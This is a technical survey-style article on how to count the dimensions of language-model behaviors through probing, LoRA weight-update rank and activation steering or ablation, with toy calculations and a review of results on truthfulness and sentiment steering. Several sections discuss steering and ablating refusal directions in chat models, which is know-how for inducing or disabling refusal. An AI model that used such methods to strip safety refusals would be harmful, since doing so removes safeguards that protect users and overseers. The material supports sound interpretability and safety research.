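# Three ways to count the dimensions of a language model's behavior: representation, weight update and causal control

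## What "one direction" can mean: three counts and how each is measured

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies activations, often report that a whole behavior has a very simple basis in these numbers, usually by saying that it "is one direction". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) makes this claim about chat models' refusal of harmful requests. Others have made similar claims about truthfulness, sentiment and emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can appear after further training (fine-tuning) on narrowly harmful data.

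The claim that a behavior is "one direction" can mean three things. It may mean that one direction in the activations is enough to tell whether the behavior is present, which researchers test by fitting a classifier. It may mean that a rank-one change to a weight matrix, the simplest kind, is enough to produce the behavior, which they test by training a model. Or it may mean that pushing the activations along one direction, or removing their variation along it, switches the behavior on or off, which they test by editing the activations of a running model. The corresponding counts are the representational dimension, the update rank and the causal dimension. A value of one for any of these does not determine the other two.

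### The residual stream, directions and linear representation

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds its output back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers before. The paper describes it as a communication channel because it carries information between layers but does no processing itself. The stream's width, d, ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

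The individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special, because rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore talk about directions. A direction is a vector r of length one, and the dot product x·r measures how far an activation x extends along it. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of several directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions among them. A single attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, often works in a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions, which leaves many of the stream's dimensions free for other information.

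What connects directions with behavior is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) writes this as a sum:

x = β₁(x)d₁ + β₂(x)d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of one concept, and βᵢ(x) is the degree to which that concept is present. The sum can have more terms than the stream has dimensions, which *Toy Models of Superposition* calls superposition. More than d directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so measuring x along d₁ also picks up some of whatever else is present.

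The weak version of the hypothesis is that some features are directions, and the strong version is that all or nearly all are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains why the hypothesis is attractive in practice: if a single direction encodes a feature, then adding or subtracting that direction gives a direct way to control the feature. This inference goes from representation to control, so it needs to be tested separately.

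Researchers mostly extract directions from a real model in one of two ways. For the difference in means, they run the model on examples with and without the behavior, record the activations at a fixed layer and token position, average each group and subtract:

r = mean(x with the behavior) − mean(x without it)

They often rescale the result to length one. A probe is a linear classifier trained on the same activations. Training finds weights w and an offset b such that w·x + b is positive when the behavior is present and negative when it is absent.

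Both procedures return a list of d numbers, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the two lists are different kinds of object. A difference in means is a displacement between two points in activation space, while a probe is a rule for taking a measurement. Suppose both equal (1, 1) in a two-dimensional space, and the coordinates are then changed so that every value on the first axis doubles. The displacement becomes (2, 1), but the probe has to become (½, 1) to return the same readings. The cosine between them (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) drops from 1 to 0.8, although only the description of the activations has changed. Only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve the angle between a probe and a displacement, so any comparison of the two depends on a choice of how to measure length.

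### Representational dimension

One way to count directions in the activations is to find the smallest k for which a linear classifier reaches a stated accuracy using only k coordinates of x, the products x·r₁ to x·rₖ. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as linearly represented if, for some matrix W and offset b, the prediction Wx + b has an average loss no greater than a stated tolerance over a stated distribution of inputs. The number of directions the readout needs is then the smallest rank that such a W can have.

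For a yes-or-no behavior, this number is close to trivial, because a linear probe for a binary label has a single weight vector. If the probe works at all, one direction is enough. (A label with K possible values needs at most K − 1.) Larger numbers for binary labels come from a restricted search. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how models represent the correctness of an answer. They take the k directions that covary most with the label, train a probe inside the subspace those directions span, and vary k to find the best accuracy. That probe still has a single weight vector, so k measures how many candidate directions the procedure needs before some combination of them gives a good direction, given limited labeled examples.

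A more demanding count is the number of dimensions needed to hold all the information the activations contain about a concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) starts from the linear subspace hypothesis, which says that some linear subspace contains all of this information. Finding one direction in that subspace that reads out the concept well is not evidence that the subspace is one-dimensional, because other directions in it may carry the same information.

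The other way to count uses changes in activation and needs no classifier. One collects n activation differences and makes them the columns of a matrix M. The differences may be between a harmful and a harmless prompt in the same model, or between the same prompt before and after training; these are different matrices and can have different ranks. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its columns span. For measured data the exact rank is not much use, because noise makes almost every column independent of the others. Singular value decomposition offers something better. It writes M as a sum of rank-one pieces of decreasing size, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the effective rank is the number of pieces that one needs for most of the matrix. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, defines it as the smallest k for which

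σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ (1 − ε)(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

and sets ε to 0.05, so that the k pieces capture 95% of the matrix's squared size.

Subtracting the average difference first can greatly change the effective rank. Suppose a shift common to all prompts makes up 96% of the squared size, and four further components make up 1% each. The effective rank is 1. Without the common shift, the four remaining components give an effective rank of 4. Both figures are correct. The first describes how concentrated the whole change is, and the second describes how much the change varies from prompt to prompt. Yao and colleagues also point out that stretching some axes of the activation space can change the effective rank but leaves the exact rank the same.

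Nakamura also warns against reading too much into a low effective rank. It measures the resulting change in the residual stream, and even a long nonlinear computation can write its result in very few directions. We would also expect low effective rank from linearly represented concepts in general, so a low value alone does not distinguish a safety behavior.

### Update rank

Fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W with W + ΔW. The rank of ΔW is the number of independent output directions along which the change can act. Ordinary fine-tuning puts no limit on it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, does. It freezes W and trains only a product of two thin matrices:

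ΔW = BA

If W has d rows and p columns, then B is d × m and A is m × p, so the rank of ΔW is at most m. (Papers on LoRA usually call this cap r, but work on steering uses r for a direction.) The cap was meant to reduce the number of trainable parameters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a cap of one reduces it from 16.8 million to 8,192. Hu and colleagues also based the design on the hypothesis that the weight changes of fine-tuning have a low "intrinsic rank" even without the cap.

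With m = 1, A is a single row a and B a single column b, and the effect on an input x is

ΔWx = (a·x)b

*Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, a review by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes A as projecting down and B as projecting up. A rank-one update measures its input along one direction and adds output along one direction, b. This differs from adding a constant vector because the amount of b depends on the token. Later layers respond to b nonlinearly, so their activations can change along many directions at once. A "rank-one adapter" may have rank one in each of dozens of matrices, so the rank means little without the number of matrices.

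The rank of a weight update can mean two different numbers. The smallest sufficient rank is the lowest rank cap at which the trained behavior passes a set threshold, found by training with a cap of one, then two, then four, and so on. The produced rank describes a single finished run and is measured from the singular values of that run's ΔW. Ordinary training has no term that minimizes rank, so even when one dimension would be enough, a run with a cap of 64 may spread the change over all 64 dimensions, or it may leave most of them nearly unused.

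If a run with exact rank 64 succeeds, rank 64 is enough to produce the behavior. To show that the update's effective rank is also enough, someone has to cut the update down to its largest components and check that the behavior survives, because the discarded 5% may have been needed. If training with the rank capped at one fails, that doesn't prove rank one is insufficient, because this training procedure may have missed a rank-one change that would produce the behavior.

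### Causal dimension

The remaining experiments edit the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, and ablation projects the direction out:

steering: x′ = x + αr

ablation: x′ = x − (x·r)r

After ablation, x′·r is zero for every input, so later layers can no longer tell inputs apart by that component. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steer at one selected layer and ablate at every layer. For the steering strength, α, they choose the smallest value that brings refusals of harmful prompts to at least 90% while keeping refusals of benign prompts below a limit. Ablation has no strength to choose, and the length of the original vector does not affect it. Yao and colleagues note that Arditi and colleagues use the same difference-in-means vector for both operations, at full length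 when they add it and at length one when they project it out.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, extend both operations to k directions. Steering then adds α₁r₁ + … + αₖrₖ, and ablation becomes x′ = (I − P)x, where P is the projection onto the span of the k directions. They steer on prompts that would not normally produce the behavior, to test whether the directions are sufficient for it, and ablate on prompts that normally would, as evidence that the directions are necessary.

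These tests give separate counts, one for inducing the behavior and one for removing it. If a model has two independent internal signals, either of which triggers a refusal, adding one is enough to make it refuse, but stopping refusals requires removing both. If the model instead needed both signals at once to refuse, removing either one would be enough to stop refusals.

If the coefficients are the same for every input, α₁r₁ + … + αₖrₖ is a single vector, so steering with k directions means adding one vector chosen from a k-dimensional space. An inducing count above one then describes how many dimensions had to be searched to find that vector. It describes control only when the coefficients vary with the input, for instance because different prompts need different steering vectors.

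Wang and colleagues combine both tests into a single number. They call a behavior t-dimensionally steerable if steering and ablation both improve as the subspace grows to t dimensions and level off beyond t. This standard is sensible for a practical steering method but less suited to describing a mechanism. The model with two triggers would have no single t, because its inducing count is one and its removing count is two.

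Cho and colleagues point out that successfully steering with or erasing one direction does not show that the mechanism is one-dimensional. Steering shows that the direction takes part in producing the output, but the rest of the mechanism could have any number of dimensions. When successful erasure means that a probe can no longer detect the concept, removing one suitable direction is enough however many dimensions the mechanism has, because the removal makes the averages of the two groups coincide and no linear classifier can then usefully separate them. To bound the number of dimensions, Cho and colleagues use distributed alignment search, which learns a k-dimensional subspace and swaps the part of the activation that lies in it between two examples, such as a correct and an incorrect answer. If the swap flips the prediction at some small k, then k dimensions are enough to carry the effect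 at that layer.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) separate three claims about a concept: that all its pairs of opposites (king and queen, say) differ within a shared subspace, that a probe can measure it, and that an added vector can change it. None of these claims concerns the rank of a weight change. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes how their account ties probing to the space of output words and steering to the space of input contexts. With a suitable inner product, the rule that fixes lengths and angles, the three claims provably become one. But the proof covers only the last layer before the output, whereas much probing and steering takes place in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues, who discuss this work at length, conclude that whether a feature becomes readable and whether the model uses it are logically distinct questions.

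### What each count is relative to

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation has no definite truth value until it specifies a model, a location inside it, a feature and a dataset. A claim about any of the counts here must also specify these four things, along with some others.

| Count | How one obtains it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Directions for a linear readout | Fewest directions at which a classifier reaches the target accuracy | Layer, token position, labeled prompts, accuracy target, method of choosing directions |
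| Effective rank of activation differences | Singular components that capture a stated share of squared size | Which pairs, layer, token position, number of prompts, tolerance, centering |
| Smallest sufficient update rank | Lowest cap at which training passes the behavioral threshold | Training data and settings, which matrices, threshold |
| Produced update rank | Singular values of one run's ΔW | Cap, training data and settings, which matrices, tolerance |
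| Directions to induce | Fewest added directions that bring the behavior about | Layer, token positions, strength, prompts, threshold, random control |
| Directions to remove | Fewest projected-out directions that abolish the behavior | Layers, token positions, prompts, threshold, random control |

The number of prompts can set a hard limit on the measured rank. Joad and colleagues estimate each direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 that do not. In Gemma-2-9b-it, they record activations at layer 20, on a formatting token just before the response. A matrix of 32 differences between these activations could have a rank of at most 32, regardless of the model's behavior.

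The behavioral threshold also needs a condition on quality, since a model that produces gibberish does not refuse either. Wang and colleagues count a response as a success only if it is coherent and shows the intended change. Ablation can produce incoherent responses because, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) observes, nothing guarantees that the edited activation is meaningful. If x·r is around 10 on harmless prompts and around 14 on harmful ones, ablation sets both to zero, a value that may never occur in ordinary use.

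Almost any large enough push will change what a model writes, and so will deleting enough of its activations. An effect is therefore evidence about a particular direction only to the extent that the same intervention with a random direction does less. For steering, the matching control is a random vector of the same length. For ablation, it is a random subspace of the same dimension at the same layers, which Nakamura uses. Cho and colleagues add a random direction perpendicular to the learned one, so the control contains none of it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports causal effects as the margin above the effect of a random rank-one intervention.

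Ablating subspaces of equal dimension can still disturb a model by different amounts. In a stream of width 4,096, a random three-dimensional subspace holds on average 3/4,096 of an activation's squared length, or about 0.07%. Three directions that a researcher picked because activations are large along them may hold a considerable share. Ablating those three could disrupt the model far more than the random ablation does, even if they had no special connection with the behavior. A stricter control removes an equal amount of activation, or equally prominent directions unrelated to the behavior. Readouts need to be compared with a probe trained on shuffled labels, and weight changes with an adapter of the same rank trained on innocuous data.

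## A worked example in which the three counts differ

We can compute all three counts by hand for a toy model with a three-dimensional residual stream. Suppose three equally common kinds of input trigger a behavior, with activations (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) at some layer. All other inputs have the activation (0, 0, 0) at that layer, and the rest of the model produces the behavior if any coordinate exceeds 0.5.

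| Count | Value in the toy system |
|---|---|
| Directions for a linear readout | 1 |
| Effective rank of the activation differences | 3, or 2 after centering |
| Directions to induce | 1 |
| Directions to remove | 3 |
| Smallest sufficient update rank | 1, given a constant coordinate |

### Reading, inducing and removing

Projecting an activation x onto the direction r = (1, 1, 1)/√3 gives 2/√3, or about 1.15, for every triggering input and 0 for every other input, so any cutoff between these values classifies every input correctly. The difference in means points in the same direction, because the triggering activations average to (2/3, 2/3, 2/3).

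The triggering activations are at right angles to each other and span all three dimensions. Their differences from (0, 0, 0) form a matrix with three singular values of 2. Two components capture only two-thirds of the sum of its squared entries, so the effective rank at 95% is 3. Subtracting the average of the activations first leaves (4/3, −2/3, −2/3), (−2/3, 4/3, −2/3) and (−2/3, −2/3, 4/3), which span only two dimensions because they sum to zero.

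Inducing the behavior takes one direction. Adding 0.6 along the first axis turns (0, 0, 0) into (0.6, 0, 0), which fires. Adding the difference in means at full length also works, since each coordinate becomes 2/3. Any direction with at least one positive coordinate works if the push is long enough, and seven-eighths of random directions meet that condition. At length 0.6, only a quarter of random directions work, so how much a direction stands out from a random control depends on the steering strength. Many directions can each induce the behavior even when the inducing count is one, and researchers have found whole cones of directions that induce refusal.

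Removal is harder. Ablating r from the first triggering activation gives

(2, 0, 0) − (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) = (4/3, −2/3, −2/3)

The first coordinate is still well above 0.5, so the behavior still occurs, and by symmetry the same is true for the other two triggers. Projecting out this direction does not remove the behavior, even though the direction detects it perfectly and induces it when added.

No other choice of one or two directions does better. Projecting out k directions applies a projection Q onto the remaining 3 − k dimensions. The first coordinate of the trigger (2, 0, 0) becomes 2Q₁₁, and the corresponding coordinates of the other two triggers become 2Q₂₂ and 2Q₃₃. The diagonal entries of Q sum to 3 − k, so at least one of these coordinates is 2(3 − k)/3 or more. This bound is 4/3 for one direction and 2/3 for two, both above 0.5, so stopping every trigger requires removing all three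 directions.

This count depends on the threshold as well as the geometry. For the same activations, removing two well-chosen directions would be enough at a threshold of 0.7, and removing r alone would be enough at 1.5. The count also applies only to removing directions by projection. Adding the fixed vector (−2, −2, −2) instead turns (2, 0, 0) into (0, −2, −2) and suppresses all three triggers at once.

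### A rank-one weight change

To find the update rank, suppose every activation has a fourth coordinate that always equals 1, the next weight matrix is the identity, and the threshold applies to the first three outputs of that matrix. Take the rank-one update ΔWx = (a·x)b with a = (0, 0, 0, 1) and b = (1, 0, 0, 0). Since a·x is 1 for every input, the update always adds b. The first output is then at least 1, so the behavior fires on every input.

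Without the constant coordinate, no change to this matrix, of any rank, would make the other inputs fire, because every matrix maps (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0). A rank-one change is also enough to switch the behavior off. Setting b to (−2, −2, −2, 0) suppresses every trigger, whereas ablation has to remove three directions to do the same.

The number of directions ablated can set an upper bound on the rank of the weight change needed, but the reverse does not hold. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) shows that a linear edit of rank K to the activations just before a weight matrix is algebraically the same as a change of rank at most K to that matrix. For ablation, W(I − P)x = (W − WP)x, where P projects onto the ablated directions. If ablating three directions at that point removes a behavior, some weight change of rank three or less also removes it. The smallest sufficient rank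 can be lower, as it is in this example. The equivalence holds only at that matrix, and does not make the edit equivalent to a LoRA adapter trained throughout a nonlinear transformer.

### How far the rank of an update carries

A bound on activation changes does hold for a single matrix. Suppose the columns of a matrix X are inputs to a layer. If the update leaves these inputs unchanged, it changes the layer's linear output by ΔW·X. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, so a rank-one update can move that output along only one direction, no matter how many prompts are tested.

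The bound no longer holds once the output passes through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that before the ReLU, a layer produces the values below for three inputs, and a rank-one update adds (1, 1, 1) to each input's values.

| Before the ReLU | After the shift | ReLU output without the update | ReLU output with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
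| (2, −5, −5) | (3, −4, −4) | (2, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (−5, 2, −5) | (−4, 3, −4) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (−5, −5, 2) | (−4, −4, 3) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 1) |

The shifts have rank one, but the changes after the ReLU have rank three because each input has a different coordinate above zero, and the shift passes through only at that coordinate. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) makes the same distinction in general, stating that an adapter's influence on activations is low-rank before nonlinear functions apply and that these functions break the simple propagation of low rank.

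Depth breaks the bound even without nonlinear functions. If two successive linear layers both change, the change in their combined effect is

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) − W₂W₁ = ΔW₂(W₁ + ΔW₁) + W₂ΔW₁

Each term on the right can have the same rank as its own update, so two rank-one updates can produce a total change of rank two. For example, if both layers are the identity, one update can double the first coordinate and the other the second. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, extend this to L linear layers with updates of rank R, where the total change has rank at most RL. They prove that, under mild conditions on the weights, well-chosen updates can produce the best rank-RL approximation to any target change. Rank-one adapters in 32 such layers could therefore produce a total change of rank 32.

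Zeng and Lee proved a similar result for transformers. Under mild conditions, adapters with a rank of half the embedding size can turn one transformer into any other of the same size. These results prove only that suitable adapters exist.

The mismatch also runs the other way, because a higher-rank update can act almost like one added vector. Let ΔW be the 2 × 2 identity, whose two singular values are equal, so that its effective rank is 2. Each input's shift is then the input itself. For the inputs (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5), the cosine between the shifts is

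(100 − 0.25)/(100 + 0.25) = 0.995

A single component captures 99.75% of the shifts' squared size, so their effective rank is 1. The rank is this low because the chosen inputs nearly coincide. For the inputs (10, 0.5) and (0.5, 10), the same update produces shifts with a cosine of only about 0.1. Rank-64 fine-tunes of real models can also act nearly as a constant vector. So even if a fine-tune shifts all tested prompts in the same direction, its weight change may not have rank one.

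### Why one direction is enough to defeat linear probes

In the toy system, ablating r leaves the behavior intact but stops every linear probe from working. After the ablation, the three triggering activations average to (0, 0, 0), and so do the others. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) defines activations as linearly guarding a label if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function (a class that includes the usual ones for training probes). It proves that this holds if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

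If the class means coincide, a linear predictor with a convex loss can do no better than a constant. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each example with the mean of its class never raises the expected loss, and here the replacement makes all examples the same point. Conversely, if the means differ, giving a constant predictor a small weight in the direction of their difference lowers its cross-entropy loss.

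For a binary label, projecting out the difference in means at right angles is therefore enough, but it changes the activations more than necessary. The method that Belrose and colleagues call LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest change on average:

x′ = x − S⁻¹PS(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, S rescales the space so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and P projects onto the rescaled difference in means. In the toy system, where half of all inputs trigger the behavior, LEACE turns (2, 0, 0) into (5/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (0, 0, 0) into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The two groups now have equal means, but the behavior still occurs on exactly the same inputs.

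An older method gives much larger counts. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier, projects out its weight vector, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. On word vectors labeled as male-biased or female-biased, 35 rounds lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace.

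The theorem suggests that the number of rounds depends mostly on the procedure and is poor evidence for the dimension of a concept. A classifier's weight vector is usually not parallel to the difference in means, so projecting it out leaves part of that difference. If the means differ by (2, 0) and the classifier points along (1, 1), the projection leaves a difference of (1, −1), from which the next classifier can learn. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one projection along the difference in means hides gender about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. Belrose and colleagues compared the methods on 18 part-of-speech tags in the language model BERT. After twenty rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still beat majority guessing, whereas LEACE removed only 17 dimensions.

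A nonlinear model can still distinguish groups whose means are equal. After erasure in the toy system, the rule "any coordinate above 0.5" still separates the two groups perfectly, because it depends on how the activations spread around their mean. Ravfogel and colleagues also found that a small ReLU network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured the gap on a larger scale, with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. After LEACE, linear probes scored 0.538 to 0.554 on new images, close to chance (0.5), but small nonlinear networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. The guarantee also covers only the data as a whole. When He and colleagues erased the presence of a chest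 tube from X-ray representations, a linear probe still did slightly better than chance within each of the two diagnosis groups (0.564 and 0.530), even on the data used to fit the eraser.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) aim to protect against nonlinear probes as well, and track how much other useful information this removes. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting against every nonlinear probe is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, because the activations could in principle hold the information in encrypted form.

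Linear erasure can still serve as a causal test. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase linearly readable information about parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random subspaces of the same rank left the loss at 0.69, so the model does rely on this information. But another eraser that also defeats all linear probes raised the loss to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues attribute the excess to damage to other features, so the size of a causal effect depends on the erasure method as well as on the information erased.

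### When patching and ablation disagree

The toy behavior is easy to induce and hard to remove because it has three separate triggers. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) analyzes a similar gap between two common experiments. Activation patching runs the model on one input, the receiver, but replaces a component's activation with its value on another input, the donor. Weight-space ablation projects directions out of a component's weights, which affects the model on every input.

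The theory writes the computation as a sum:

F(x) = F₀(x) + α₁(x)v₁ + … + αₖ(x)vₖ

Khemais calls each fixed direction vᵢ, together with its varying amount αᵢ(x), a carrier. In practice a carrier is an attention head or an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The sign of a linear readout of F(x) decides the model's answer. If one unit of carrier i moves the readout by βᵢ, the two experiments change the receiver's readout as follows:

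patching: βᵢ(αᵢ(donor) − αᵢ(receiver))

ablation: −βᵢαᵢ(receiver)

The effect of patching a carrier depends on how much its amount differs between the donor and the receiver, while the effect of ablating it depends on its amount on the receiver. Neither quantity bounds the other. Khemais gives an example in which the receiver's readout is −1, every βᵢ is 1, and each carrier has the amount −½ on the receiver and 1 on the donor. Patching any one carrier adds 1.5 to the readout, which raises it to +0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating any one adds only 0.5, so the answer stays the same. If there are three or more carriers, flipping the answer by ablation requires ablating three. An ablation that leaves the answer unchanged is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

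The disagreement comes from the difference between swapping in another input's value and removing the component's own, not from editing weights in one experiment and activations in the other. Khemais proves that projecting the same directions out of a single component's activations or out of its output weights gives identical results everywhere in the network.

The theory also covers "conditional collapse", in which a network that handled two kinds of input differently starts to treat them alike. Suppose the readout is +5 on a question in one format and −3 on the same question in another. Ablating a set of carriers moves both readouts to the midpoint, +1, exactly when the amounts it removes from the two readouts average to zero and the set accounts for the entire difference between them. The network then treats both versions as if they were in the first format, so it gets the second one wrong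 in a predictable way.

In a real transformer the carriers are not independent. Ablating an attention head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, so the MLP's output changes too. Khemais derives this interaction exactly and shows that it vanishes when one ablates only the MLP.

Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to look up values in two question formats. In one network, patching a single MLP flipped 85% of answers, but ablating the weights behind it left 57% of answers correct. In another, ablating one head made the network treat both formats as the second, while ablating that head and the MLP in its layer made it treat both as the first. The idealized theory rules out this reversal if both sets of ablated components meet its conditions. Across 39 combinations of ablated carriers, the theory predicted the network's answers less accurately when the interaction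 was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83). A cutoff cleanly separated good predictions from bad in the first 14 combinations, but it failed when Khemais applied it to all 39.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) examines how a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, identifies the recipient in a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". Collapse and the disagreement between patching and ablation each appeared in most of the five test cases, but each was weak or absent in at least one. Three cases had a measurable interaction between components in different layers, and the exact single-layer result does not apply to such interactions.

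## Truthfulness and sentiment: the direction that detects best is not the one that steers best

In the toy system, the difference in means detected the behavior, and adding it also induced the behavior. In real models, the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for steering the output toward it, even when each task needs only one direction. This happens with truthfulness and sentiment, mainly because of how activations scatter around their averages. In the toy system this scatter was symmetric, so it made no difference.

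### Why the best probe tilts away from the mean difference

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) works through an example from brain imaging that applies directly here. Two channels record activity in two conditions, with averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's average differs between the conditions. Within each condition, the first channel has a variance of 1.02 and the second has a variance of 0.15. Their covariance is −0.30, so noise that raises the first channel tends to lower the second.

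The best linear classifier here weights the channels (1, 2), not (1, 0). Both weightings put the averages 3 apart, but with (1, 2) the variance within each condition falls from 1.02 to 0.42, because the second channel cancels part of the noise in the first. The second channel gets twice the weight although its average is the same in both conditions. In general, if Δμ is the difference in means and Σ the covariance within the classes, the direction that best separates the classes relative to their spread is the Fisher discriminant:

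w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Haufe and colleagues call a weighting like (1, 2) a filter and a direction like (1, 0) a pattern. The filter extracts the signal, and the pattern shows where the signal is. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern up to scale, here as (0.42, 0). Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to choose where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

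Steering poses a similar risk. If a model's later layers responded only to the first channel, a push of length one along the pattern would move that channel by 1, while an equally long push along the filter would move it by only 0.45. But if the later layers combined the two channels with weights 1 and 2, a push along the filter would have 2.2 times the effect of one along the pattern. Covariance explains why the two directions can differ, but finding out which one a model responds to takes an experiment.

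### Reading and steering along one family of directions

Earlier comparisons mostly set one trained probe against the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous family that runs between the two ends:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, λI is much larger than the covariance Σ, and w(λ) points nearly along the mean difference. As λ shrinks, w(λ) turns toward the Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-channel example, τ is 0.585, and the angle between w(λ) and the mean difference is 63 degrees at λ = 0, 22 degrees at λ = τ and 3 degrees at λ = 10τ.

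Sadeghi and Becker estimated Σ from real activations on 2,944 answers or 1,000 reviews, fewer than the stream has dimensions, so Σ has no inverse and the small-λ end is not exactly the Fisher discriminant. As λ approaches zero, w(λ) instead approaches the part of Δμ that lies outside all the variation within the classes. Probes trained by logistic regression may also find other directions with so few examples, so the results apply only to this family.

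The models were instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Reading and steering were both done at a layer slightly less than halfway up each model. The truthfulness data were true and false answers from the TruthfulQA question set, and the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to the best wrong one. The sentiment data were positive and negative Yelp reviews, and the steering effect was the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

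Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at a fixed side effect, so that none would look better merely because it disturbed the model more. On 200 neutral sentences, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token predictions without and with the push. This divergence is zero when the two probability distributions are identical. They then set each direction's strength so that the average divergence reached a small fixed value, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats depending on the model and concept. Two pushes that reach the same value on neutral text may still disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

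In all six combinations of model and concept, detection worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was strongest at λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The "selected direction" is the one that steered best on half of the held-out data, and its effect is measured on the other half.

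| Concept and model | Direction at λ = τ | The same, matched texts | Selected direction | The same, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

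For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ was an excellent probe but had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect, and no direction clearly steered better than the mean difference. For sentiment, an intermediate direction at first seemed better, steering 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference.

Much of that gain came from a mismatch between texts. The sentiment probe used the first 120 words of each review, whereas the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from the steering prompts, the gain vanished in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The large ratio for truthfulness in Gemma with matched texts mostly reflects a weaker baseline, because removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19 nats.

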